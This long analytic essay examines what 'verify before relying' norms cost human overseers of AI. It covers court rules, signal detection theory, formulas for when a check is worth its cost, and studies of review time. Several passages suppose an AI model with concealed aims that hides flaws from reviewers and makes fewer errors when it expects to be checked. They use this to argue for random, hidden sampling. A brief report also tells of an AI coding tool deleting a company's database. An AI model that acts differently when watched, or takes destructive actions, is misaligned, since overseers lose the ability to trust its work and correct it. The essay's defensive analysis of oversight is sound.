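# What verification-first norms cost when humans oversee AI

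## What a verification-first norm asks of overseers

A verification-first norm forbids people to rely on anything an AI system produces until a human has checked it. Courts, law firms, software teams and AI companies all use some version of it. *From ‘trust but verify’ to ‘do not trust until verified’*, a post by Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, traces the shift to cases such as *Mata v. Avianca*. In that case, a federal court in New York sanctioned attorneys in 2023 for filing citations that an AI tool had made up.

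The norm applies to the overseer, the person responsible for catching and stopping an AI system's errors. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when it creates a risk. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm. By that measure, checking is only a means of reducing harm, and a team can check a lot and still prevent little of it.

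### What the overseer has to judge

Suppose a software engineer reviews the work of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps by itself, editing files and running commands. The company has asked the agent to fix a fault in its billing program. The agent's output is the changed code, usually presented as a diff (a list of the lines it added and removed). The agent also writes an explanation of what caused the fault, what it changed and which tests it ran. Before the company gave the agent access to the billing program, somebody read an evaluation report on the underlying model, in which the developer or an outside tester describes how the model performed and behaved in tests.

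Each of these needs a different kind of check. The reviewer can run the changed code and compare the explanation with the diff and the record of commands, at least where the explanation covers what the agent did and not why. The evaluation report is harder to check, because doing so properly would mean repeating the tests, and a reviewer on a billing team has neither the access nor the time. Some of the agent's steps have effects of their own, such as deleting a table from a database, and checking those does little good unless it happens before the step is taken.

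### Three versions of the norm

"Verify first" can mean three things, and an overseer can adopt any one of them without the others. It can be a rule of conduct, which is to check everything before using it. It can be an attitude of default distrust, which means assuming each output is probably wrong before looking at any evidence about it. Or it can be a burden of proof, under which the producer must show that the work is right and the overseer may send back anything that arrives without such evidence.

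People who doubt an AI's output often don't check it every time. Sonar, a code review company, surveyed developers and found that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it to the project's record. Sonar has a commercial interest in that gap, and the 48% excludes developers who check nine changes in ten.

An overseer can also carry out checks without distrusting the system. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on the people who run automated industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) discusses a classic method of keeping operators attentive, which is to make them keep a written log of the readings. But Bainbridge observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A reviewer can likewise follow the rule by scrolling through a diff and ticking the box without noticing what the diff contains.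 Checking without distrust can still work well, though. An engineer who expects the agent's code to be fine may run the full set of tests out of routine, and the tests will expose a fault regardless of what the engineer expected.

Under a verification-first norm, the agent has to show that its work is correct, so the overseer doesn't have to prove it wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a site where every agent output arrives as a diff in a validated format, which the human can inspect, run, revise or reject before it can affect the live system. Checking the output should take the reviewer less effort than accepting it without thought. A reviewer on such a site could reject an untested change without reading it or deciding whether it is wrong, and could accept a change without personally checking anything if its tests pass.

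Lawyers in New York have nearly the opposite arrangement. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) found that the state's court rules and bar guidance on AI tell users to understand each tool's limits and verify its output, although the evidence needed to do this (how often a tool fails at a given legal task, how badly, and how detectably) does not exist. The filer has to do the checking, but nobody is required to supply that evidence. Williams also notes that these documents hardly mention trust, since "law regulates conduct, not attitudes".

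### Doubting, checking and relying

Each decision can be separated in a similar way. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of people using AI advice and distinguishes three things that the studies often conflate: skepticism, verification and reliance. Skepticism is recognising that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking. Verification is checking it against one or more other sources. The review separates attempted from successful verification, because people can check a response and still miss the error. Reliance is whether the response affects the decision.

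In the billing example, the reviewer might suspect that the fix mishandles refunds but approve it anyway because a meeting starts in five minutes. The reviewer is then skeptical but relies on the fix without verifying it. The reviewer might instead run the tests, which don't cover refunds, and approve wrong code believing it is correct. The reviewer could also reject good code on a hunch.

One of the reviewed studies, by Liu and colleagues, planted plausible misinformation in a language model's answers and logged 77 people as they worked with the model. One habit that distinguished the people who relied on it too much was accepting the misinformation despite hesitating over it.

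The distinction between skepticism and reliance matters because default distrust affects people's skepticism, while the harm comes through their reliance. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly every study measured reliance and few measured skepticism directly. If a warning leads people to follow an AI less, measuring only reliance doesn't show whether they caught more errors or just followed the AI less regardless of whether it was right.

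### Relying too much and too little

Concern about how well people can oversee machines is much older than language models. It comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Bainbridge's central irony was that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge cites evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A person also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when the computer works faster and weighs more factors. And an operator who only watches loses practice in the skills needed to take over.

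The field takes the terms misuse and disuse from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, to which they traced failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and they named false alarms as a common cause. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives a case of each. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

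Overseers over-rely on AI when they accept wrong outputs and under-rely on it when they reject correct ones. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. Experimenters have documented this bias in many settings. A verification-first norm is mainly a remedy for over-reliance.

Measuring an overseer's performance requires two numbers. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs the overseer stops, and the wrongful rejection rate is the share of correct outputs the overseer stops. A reviewer who rejected every change the agent proposed would have a perfect catch rate but would also discard every good fix. Gaube and colleagues make the same distinction between error detection, where the overseer identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it, and synergy, a more demanding goal where the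 overseer corrects errors and leaves sound outputs alone. Default distrust is obviously connected to error detection, but its connection to synergy is much less certain.

### Where the norm is in force

The clearest professional version of this norm is in law. The New York State Unified Court System's *Part 161. Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), in effect since June 1, 2026, allows people to use AI to prepare court papers and does not require them to disclose it. Its model rule, which judges may adopt, requires anyone who uses AI, including people without a lawyer, to "carefully review" the paper and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Signing the paper certifies that this review took place, and the court may impose sanctions if it did not. The duty applies only where a judge adopts the model rule, though signers already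 answer under older rules for false factual statements and frivolous arguments.

Courts enforce such duties. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three attorneys had broken conduct rules over AI-generated authorities in a brief. The judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility. A public database that Williams cites had logged more than 2,293 incidents of AI hallucination, meaning plausible but invented content.

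A firm can have an AI policy without anyone checking the work. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the commentator Brinsa describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned that some quotations in his brief were invented, he deleted the quotation marks and refiled the brief without correcting its description of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

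Lawyers disagree about how strict the duty to verify should be. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) ties the amount of checking to the tool and the task, and lets a lawyer check less when prior testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. An article in the National Law Review objects that tools change constantly, so a lawyer's experience last week may not predict reliability today. This is a good objection to relying on habit but a weaker one to relying on testing, which a firm can repeat after each update. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) takes a middle position, making individual checking of every AI-generated reference the default for students but considering it inefficient to spend the same effort on every tool and task.

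AI companies tell all their users to verify output. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) tell users not to rely on any output or action "without independently confirming their accuracy", which applies the norm to everything the model produces. Anthropic's help page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* asks for less. It tells users to scrutinize high-stakes advice carefully and to look at the cited sources when the model has searched the web. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, with human review "as appropriate". The familiar notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is only a reminder, and users have to work out for themselves what to check.

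Such notices may protect the company less than it hopes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the website.

Outside the professions, the norm is mostly an informal working habit. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, found that people checked AI drafts when correctness, traceability or reputation was at stake, sometimes just by switching to Google. The head of an outdoor recreation company let AI write drafts on the understanding that "someone has to check factual".

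### The case for the norm

The strongest argument for checking everything is that errors from language models do not look like errors. Blanchard and colleagues point out that invented answers can be as fluent and confident as correct ones, and Anthropic's terms warn that an output may appear accurate because it is detailed. People also seldom question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. An overseer who checks only what looks suspicious may therefore miss errors, whereas one who follows a fixed rule checks even when nothing looks wrong.

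Training may also have left a model with flawed aims, so that it pursues something its developers did not intend. A model trying to get something past its reviewer would put the problem where the reviewer was least likely to look, whereas ordinary mistakes are not deliberately hidden. A long run of good work would also be weaker evidence of safety, because such a model would behave well under observation too. This is a reason to check even when the visible error rate is very low, but it justifies only checks that could expose a concealed flaw, which a quick read of the diff may not do.

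Some losses also cannot be undone. In July 2025, The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) reported that Replit, an AI coding tool, had erroneously deleted a company's entire database. Reviewing the command afterwards does not prevent the deletion, whether or not the company can restore its data. When an action is destructive and a check takes a minute, the case for checking first is very strong.

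*Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that even if AI systems could verify their own outputs without error, high-stakes fields would still need a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use. This justifies requiring a human signature, but it justifies a full human check only if understanding the content requires one. It probably does in the billing example, but not for a batch of spelling corrections.

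None of these arguments shows that a person told to check everything will check well. Williams points out that reviewing a document can expose a fabricated citation but not a controlling case the tool missed. Finding that case requires redoing the research, and then the tool has saved nothing. Thomson Reuters urges mandatory review of all AI-generated work but concedes in the same post that checking every assertion by hand is "unrealistic at scale". Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

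That last result is the troubling one for anyone setting a rule. An organisation can weigh slower work against the errors it avoids. But if a reviewer spends the afternoon on forty harmless changes and skims the forty-first, which deletes customer records, the checking has used up the attention that the dangerous change needed. We therefore need to ask how much time and attention the norm takes at each of the overseer's tasks, and when it weakens oversight itself.

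## Working out whether a check is worth its cost

A reviewer spends time on a check whether or not it turns up an error. To decide whether the check is worth making, the reviewer must weigh that time against the loss the check is likely to prevent. A short formula covers the basic case.

### The rule for a single output

In the billing example, each code change from the agent has some chance p of being wrong, and the company loses L if a wrong change goes live. If the reviewer approves a change without checking it, the expected loss is p·L.

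A check costs c, which is mostly the reviewer's time. It catches a wrong change with probability h, the catch rate, so an expected loss of p·(1 − h)·L remains. The reviewer will also sometimes reject a change that was fine. If f is the wrongful rejection rate and R is the cost of each wrongful rejection (the agent redoes work that was already right, say, and the fix goes out a day late), this adds (1 − p)·f·R. Checking is therefore cheaper than not checking when

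p·h·L > c + (1 − p)·f·R

The left side is the loss the check prevents on average, and the right side is what the check costs. L should exclude the cost of repairing the error, since the company pays for that even when the reviewer catches the error in time.

Suppose a wrong change costs the company $5,000. A check costs $40 and catches 70% of errors, but the reviewer also wrongly rejects 5% of correct changes, which costs $200 each time. If 2% of the agent's changes are wrong, a check prevents $70 of loss on average and costs $49.80, including the cost of wrongful rejections, so it is worth making. If 1% are wrong, it prevents $35 and costs $49.90, so the company loses about $15 per check. The break-even error rate is about 1.4%.

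Most reviewers would hardly notice the difference between one error in fifty changes and one in a hundred, but the check is worth its cost at the first rate and not at the second. The loss from an error and the cost of the check matter just as much. If a wrong change lost $2,500, the check would no longer be worth its cost at a 2% error rate. If an automated test suite did the same job for $5, it would be worth its cost at 1%. A rule to check everything ignores these differences, so it is right only where errors are common or expensive enough, or checks cheap enough, across everything it covers.

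The formula compares checking with approving unchecked, but the reviewer can also reject unchecked, which matters when the stakes are very high. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which models when an AI agent should verify stored information before acting on it, shows that if the check is imperfect and the consequences of an error are severe enough, the best choice is to decline without checking, because even a clean result cannot justify going ahead. Suppose that in the billing example a wrong change would cost $50,000 and 2% of changes are wrong. Approving unchecked then costs $1,000 on average, and checking costs about $350, since 30% of errors still get through. Rejecting the change outright costs only $196, so it is the best choice unless somebody can build a much better check.

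Under the same model, a check has no value if every possible result would lead to the same decision. For example, a reviewer who will approve a change regardless of the test results, because the release is in an hour, may as well not run the tests.

Checks also differ in strength. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) considers a reviewer who has a weak check that produces a score and a strong check that is more reliable but takes more resources. The best policy sets two cut-offs on the score. The reviewer accepts outputs above the upper cut-off, rejects those below the lower one, and uses the strong check only for those in between. For the billing team, the weak check might be the automated tests and the strong one an engineer's close reading.

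### Suspicion and sensitivity

So far h and f have been fixed numbers. In practice, both rise as an overseer becomes more suspicious, and signal detection theory describes how they change together.

The theory comes from research on perception. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that when a person tries to detect a faint stimulus, the evidence they receive is always mixed with random noise. They must therefore set a criterion, the level of evidence at which they answer "yes, it was there". Where they set it can depend on the payoffs for being right and wrong.

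An overseer is trying to detect errors. Wrong outputs look worse to the overseer on average, but the two groups overlap, because some correct code looks odd and some faulty code looks normal. We can picture two overlapping bell curves along a scale from "looks fine" to "looks wrong", one for correct outputs and one for wrong ones. The overseer chooses a point on the scale, called the rejection threshold, and rejects everything beyond it. The distance between the centres of the two curves is the overseer's sensitivity, written d′, which measures how well the overseer can tell correct outputs from wrong ones.

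Lowering the threshold for stopping an output catches more errors but also stops more correct outputs. To avoid that tradeoff, the overseer has to get better at distinguishing errors from correct outputs, for example with better tests, more expertise or a clearer view of what the agent did.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using this theory to study human oversight of AI. They count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors, and note that identifying unfairness requires first choosing a standard of fairness. They separate sensitivity from response bias, the tendency to report an error given a certain amount of perceived evidence, and argue that features of the task, the system and the person may affect either one. Gaube and colleagues add that the perceived costs of errors and interventions shape how overseers interpret what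 they see. So an instruction to distrust everything could easily make overseers report errors on less evidence without improving their sensitivity. It would improve sensitivity only if it led them to do something different, such as reading for longer or running more tests.

Suppose the agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. One reviewer catches 70% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the correct outputs. A second reviewer is more suspicious but no better at telling right from wrong. Both have a sensitivity of about 1.8, calculated by converting each reviewer's two rates into positions on a standard bell curve and subtracting the position for wrong rejections from the position for caught errors.

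| | Catch rate | Wrongful rejection rate | Errors caught (of 50) | Correct outputs rejected (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 70% | 10% | 35 | 95 |
| More suspicious reviewer | 87% | 25% | 43.5 | 237.5 |

The extra suspicion catches about 8.5 more errors and rejects about 142 more correct outputs, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than roughly 17 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. If the second reviewer had instead caught 87% of errors by using a better test suite, with wrongful rejections still at 10%, the company would have caught the same 8.5 extra errors without the extra rejections, and its only added expense would have been the tests.

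At the earlier prices of $5,000 for a missed error and $200 for a wrongful rejection, a missed error costs 25 times as much, so the suspicious reviewer is worth having. But that depends on how often the agent is wrong. If only 20 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the same extra suspicion would catch 3.4 more errors and reject 147 more correct outputs, and a missed error would have to cost 43 times as much as a wrongful rejection to justify it.

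*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to tests of how well people correct AI-assisted work, gives the general formula for the best threshold. In simplified form, the threshold is the number of correct outputs per wrong one, divided by the cost of a missed error relative to a wrongful rejection. The overseer should reject an output when the evidence is more than that many times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. At a 5% error rate and a cost ratio of 25, the threshold is 0.76, so fairly weak evidence is enough. At a 2% error rate it is 1.96, almost exactly the first reviewer's current threshold in the table. If the costs stay the same, an overseer should therefore require stronger evidence to reject an output as the AI gets better.

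Accuracy is a poor way to compare these reviewers. Someone who approved all 1,000 outputs without reading them would be right 95% of the time, compared with 89% for the first reviewer and about 76% for the suspicious one. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that two overseers with equal accuracy may demand different amounts of evidence and so make different kinds of mistakes.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show how far the threshold can move by itself, though the overseers in their experiment were AI systems. Five language models judged whether an assistant had recommended a restaurant that met all of a user's criteria. The researchers warned the models that the assistant was sometimes wrong, told them to verify its claims, and varied how much detail it gave about its steps. Across 4,551 judgments, the models together caught at least 99% of the wrong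 recommendations at every level of detail. But as the accounts grew longer, wrongful rejections rose from 58% to 96% in the most susceptible model, while two of the five models barely changed. The evidence of each error was always on the screen, so the catch rate had almost no room to rise. Suspicion might have helped more if the errors had been harder to see.

### When there isn't time to check everything

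Most reviewers have a fixed number of hours, but the rule for a single output assumes that more time is always available at the same price. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of outputs multiplied by the time a proper review takes cannot exceed the reviewer time available. When there are too many outputs, some go unreviewed or every review becomes less thorough. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

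Suppose the billing team receives 200 outputs, of which 8 are wrong, and has 400 minutes to review them. A proper review takes ten minutes per output, so reviewing all of them would take 2,000 minutes. The team could instead spend two minutes on each output. If a two-minute check catches 20% of errors, the team finds 1.6 errors on average. Or it could pick 40 outputs at random and spend ten minutes on each. If a ten-minute check catches 80% of errors, the team finds 1.28 errors on average, fewer than it would find by skimming everything.

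The result changes if the team can pick the riskiest 40 outputs. Checking those finds more errors than skimming if they contain more than a quarter of all the errors. A random 40 would contain a fifth, so the team only needs to guess risk somewhat better than chance. If the 40 contained half the errors, the team would find 3.2, twice as many as by skimming.

A language model's errors can look just like its correct work, so ranking by appearance might be no better than random. The team can instead rank changes by stakes, which doesn't require understanding the agent's mistakes. For example, a change to the payment code can do more damage than a change to a help page. The team may not find more errors this way, but it will check the changes where L is largest.

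The comparison also depends on how many errors a quick check catches. If a two-minute check caught fewer than 16% of them, even checking a random 40 would be better than skimming. None of these plans stops most of the eight errors. If that is unacceptable, the company has to find more reviewer time or let the agent produce less.

In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) modeled how a reviewer should work when other tasks are waiting. In their model, the reviewer can estimate from a quick look how likely a draft is to be wrong, and closer review lowers the remaining risk with diminishing returns. The reviewer should check only drafts whose risk exceeds a threshold, which equals the cost of reviewer time divided by the product of the rate at which review removes risk and the cost of an escaped error. The further a draft's risk is above that threshold, the longer the review should be.

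In a congested queue, each minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so the chance of error needed to justify a review rises. In the two researchers' example, this threshold rises from about 11% to about 33% as risky drafts become more common. A draft with a one-in-four chance of being wrong would then no longer get a review. The reviewer is behaving rationally throughout, so reminding people to be careful may not fix the problem.

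Fixed checking time causes a similar problem within a single long document. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which half of all documents are clean and the other half each contain two false claims. A checker who wants to be 80% sure that a document is clean after finding nothing wrong must check 5 claims if the document has 10, but 40 if it has 80. Being 90% sure takes 7 and 53 checks, respectively. If AI makes reports longer and the time for checking stays the same, a report that passes review gives less assurance.

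### Formal models of when to verify

Several recent models calculate how much checking is best. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which the chance that an error is still unfound shrinks steadily with time. In its main example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, and wastes ten hours if it escapes. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. Above that rate, a reviewer who knows the true error rate and checks for the best length of time lets errors through at 0.85%, however good the AI is. A better AI therefore speeds up the work but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%, where the reviewer stops checking. Before then, the company can improve quality by making errors easier to find.

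In the model, a reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is can lose 33.5 minutes per task once the company has dealt with the errors that got through. A reviewer who thinks it is ten times less reliable loses about 7 minutes. Lijo's advice to "be wrong in the paranoid direction" is a decent argument for a verification-first norm.

Default distrust goes further, because it means assuming that each output has at least a 50% chance of being wrong. If the AI is actually wrong 2% of the time, a distrustful reviewer using Lijo's formulas would check each output for about 20 minutes when 4 would be enough. Even after counting the extra errors caught, that wastes about 11 minutes per output. The model also leaves out the loss from rejecting correct outputs, and including it would make distrust look worse.

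Lijo tested part of this with a Claude model reviewing financial briefs that each contained nine figures. The instructions set prices for the reviewer's time and for each missed error, so that a full check was worth its cost only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. In 96% of reviews the model checked either nothing or all nine figures, and it switched between the two close to the break-even point. When Lijo told it that 3% of drafts contained an error but the true rate was 30%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, it let no errors through. In another version, Lijo told the model to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews it called the 3% rate unverified but still checked nothing. This was one model following prices in its instructions, so the results don't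 show how people would behave.

Lijo's reviewer always uses the AI's draft. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, also let the worker do the task by hand. The worker chooses whether to delegate and how much effort s to put into verification. A worker who detects an error redoes the task. The net value of verification to the worker is

(1 − pₐ) · [(b + ℓ)·p_w − C_w] · φ(s) − C_v(s)

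In this formula, 1 − pₐ is the chance that the AI is wrong, φ(s) is the catch rate at effort s, and C_v(s) is the cost of that effort. The term in square brackets replaces L. It equals the worker's gain from succeeding instead of failing (b + ℓ), multiplied by the chance p_w that the worker gets the task right on the second attempt, minus the cost C_w of redoing it. Catching an error is therefore worth less if the worker can't reliably fix it.

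Workers in this model either work by hand, delegate without checking, or delegate and check. A slight difference in how well a worker detects errors can switch them from manual work to delegation, or raise their verification effort from nothing to a substantial amount.

Huang and colleagues also show why a rational worker may check too little. The company usually loses more from a failure than the worker does, and bears less of the effort of checking. In the billing example, suppose the reviewer bears the whole cost of checking but only a fifth of the $5,000 loss. At a 2% error rate, the check is worth $70 to the company and $14 to the reviewer, who will skip it if nobody is looking. In the model, a better AI can make things worse, because people who are poor at spotting errors may stop doing the work themselves. Paying workers for verification makes more of them verify, but only if the company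 can observe the effort, and a reviewer can easily tick a box without checking.

Two extensions of the model are relevant to a verification-first norm. In the first, workers have limited time. They may not have enough to do the work by hand or to verify carefully, so some who would otherwise have avoided the AI delegate to it without checking. In the second, workers misjudge how good the AI is. Those who overestimate it delegate too much, while those who underestimate it do more of the work by hand, which avoids some bad delegation but gives up some of the gains. Distrust leads to longer checks in Lijo's model and can lead people to stop using the tool in this one, so an organisation that encourages distrust should expect some of both.

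Huang and colleagues fitted the model to data on one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI, while the AI alone managed 36.8%. Using the AI cut the time per case by about a third. They estimate that the clinician spent most of the remaining time on verification and detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. Under the model, this clinician should work without the AI. The researchers present this single-clinician exercise as a demonstration, not a test of the model.

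Whether to use the AI depends largely on how much effort checking takes compared with doing the work. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool can be worth using even if people review every output, provided that checking takes much less effort than producing, as when the tool copies fields out of documents. It is not worth using when checking takes nearly as much effort as making the decision, as in work that is mostly judgment. Bartolucci and Vivo add that companies tend to overlook repairs, since errors that escape review often come back to the same team to fix. The AI saves attention only if review and expected repairs together take less time than manual work.

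*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that weighing a check's cost against its value will get harder. The cost of producing work with AI is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, so verification may stop being worth the cost for some tasks, even where it is still possible. A company with a strict verification-first norm would have to give those tasks back to people or not do them.

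### What the arithmetic leaves out

These calculations need a value for p, which the reviewer has to estimate from checked outputs. When errors are rare, this takes many checks. Lijo uses a standard statistical result: if a reviewer checks n outputs and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. To be that confident that the rate is below its break-even level of 1.4%, the billing team needs about 210 changes in a row without an error, assuming that the checks catch every error. If they catch only 70%, the team needs about 300. It also has to start again for a different kind of task, and probably after a major update to the model.

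Relying on the AI's own confidence doesn't avoid this problem. *The Verification Tax* (2026) shows that testing whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy takes more labelled examples as errors become rarer. The number grows with at least the inverse square of the error rate, so halving the error rate means the test needs at least four times as many examples.

Each check also teaches the team something about p that it can use in every later decision, a benefit the formula leaves out. This is a good reason to check everything when an AI system is new to a task, including outputs for which the check wouldn't be worth doing by itself. The reason weakens as the team records more results, and it disappears if nobody records them.

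The arithmetic also treats errors as independent, but they often share a cause. Suppose all 8 wrong outputs in the team's batch of 200 come from the same misunderstanding of how refunds work. A reviewer who finds one can then search for the rest. Ten-minute checks of a random 40 have about a 75% chance of catching at least one of the eight, so sampling does much better than the figure of 1.28 errors suggests. The two-minute skim has an 83% chance, but only if the reviewer has a separate chance of noticing each error. If a quick read can't reveal that kind of mistake, the reviewer will miss all eight.

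For the same reason, a single average catch rate can be misleading. In Lijo's experiment, across reviews of different depths, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the errors in which the draft gave another company's figure, but 44% to 67% of each of the other types. If an overseer is good at catching common errors that do little harm and poor at catching rare errors that do a lot, multiplying the average h by the average L overstates the check's value.

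Finally, the formula assumes that p is the same whether or not anyone checks. Huang and colleagues likewise model the AI as fixed. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, but not for a model with concealed aims that can tell when humans are watching. Suppose the agent gets 1% of changes wrong when it expects a check and 5% when it doesn't. The team measures 1%, applies the rule and stops checking. Checks and escaped errors were costing $65 per change. The team expects to lose $50 per change without checks, but it loses $250.

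The correct comparison is between the error rate without checks and the error rate with them. The team can't learn the error rate without checks from outputs that the agent knew somebody would check. It could learn that rate by checking a random sample afterwards, as long as the agent can't tell which outputs will be sampled and the checks are thorough enough to find something hidden on purpose.

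## Measuring the time checking takes and who pays for it

The calculations above used $40 as the cost of a check. A real team has to work out its own figure, which is hard because nobody can see how much attention a reviewer is giving. The reviewer is also often not the person who chose to use the AI, so the cost may never appear in the budget of the team that causes it.

### Logs, surveys and trials

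Checking time is easiest to measure in software, because code-hosting sites record every review. But these logs show when things happened, not how long anyone was concentrating. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured one stage of review as the time from the first human review until someone merged or closed the change. If a reviewer comments on a change at ten and merges it at four, this stage lasts six hours, whether the reviewer worked on the change for five minutes or the whole time. Automated accounts also made about 38% of the review entries at the company studied, so the researchers had to separate these from the human ones. Checks done elsewhere, such as running the code on a laptop, don't appear in the logs.

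Surveys can cover checking, but they record what people believe about their time. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), developers answered questions about six tasks at two points in time and, on average, reported spending less time on every task except reviewing. That average may hide differences between developers. One participant had been doing "a lot more fact checking" six months earlier, while another now spent more time asking whether code was correct, maintainable and secure. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. This is a clear sign of strain, but it doesn't measure how many hours anyone spends on review.

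A trial that compares work with and without AI doesn't depend on people's impressions. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported on two such trials with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and a random draw determined whether they could use AI on each one. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers overestimated how much AI helped by about 40 percentage points on average, which is a good reason to be wary of the surveys.

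That trial timed whole tasks, so checking was only part of the total. According to figures relayed by the programmer Simon Willison, the developers spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up AI output, and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and 9% of that is about 11 minutes, so checking alone doesn't explain the 19 extra minutes.

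The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers. Ten of them had been in the first trial, and they now took 18% less time with AI, while the newcomers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR believes the true saving is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Anyone who tries to time a person supervising several agents will have the same problem.

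METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tried to avoid this problem by counting only active human time. Every participant had eight hours to make the same script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. But the pilot only compared the two models with each other. And because a script's speed is easy to measure, we can learn little from it about work whose quality is a matter of judgment.

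Other trials have measured how long review takes. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a tool that reads a reviewer's comment and drafts a small code change, or patch, to address it. Reviewers took longer when they could see these patches, because they felt responsible for checking them as well as the author's code. The team then collapsed the patches in the reviewer's view but left them open for the author, who became responsible for checking them. In a second randomised trial, reviews took no longer than they did without the tool. Where people must check any AI output they receive, showing it to someone who doesn't need it adds unnecessary checking time.

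AI can also shorten reviews. *DeputyDev* (2025) used an experiment with more than 200 engineers to test an assistant that comments on code changes. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) reports that review time in the experiment fell by 23% per change and 40% per line. Shorter reviews are an improvement only if reviewers still catch as many errors, which review time doesn't measure.

### Anthropic's figures on its own staff

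*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the company's AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. This ratio measures how long the agents ran, not how much work people had to check. As the Korean-language summary *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026) explains, it includes the combined hours of sub-agents, the helpers that an agent starts to work alongside it. Ten sub-agents running for an hour would count as ten hours.

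*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. The weekly figures by department are 12 hours in marketing and communications; 26 in legal, policy and trust; 43 in finance and accounting; and 424 in engineering and research. A week has only 168 hours, so nobody in engineering and research could follow a rule to read everything. Someone there who read for 40 hours a week would get through about 9% of what their agents produce.

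Wilmers and colleagues calculated these hours from the amount of text, assuming that people read 250 words a minute. This probably counts too much text, since much of what an agent writes is intermediate work that nobody will rely on. But it also allows too little time for checking, because checking a contract or a piece of code takes much longer than reading it.

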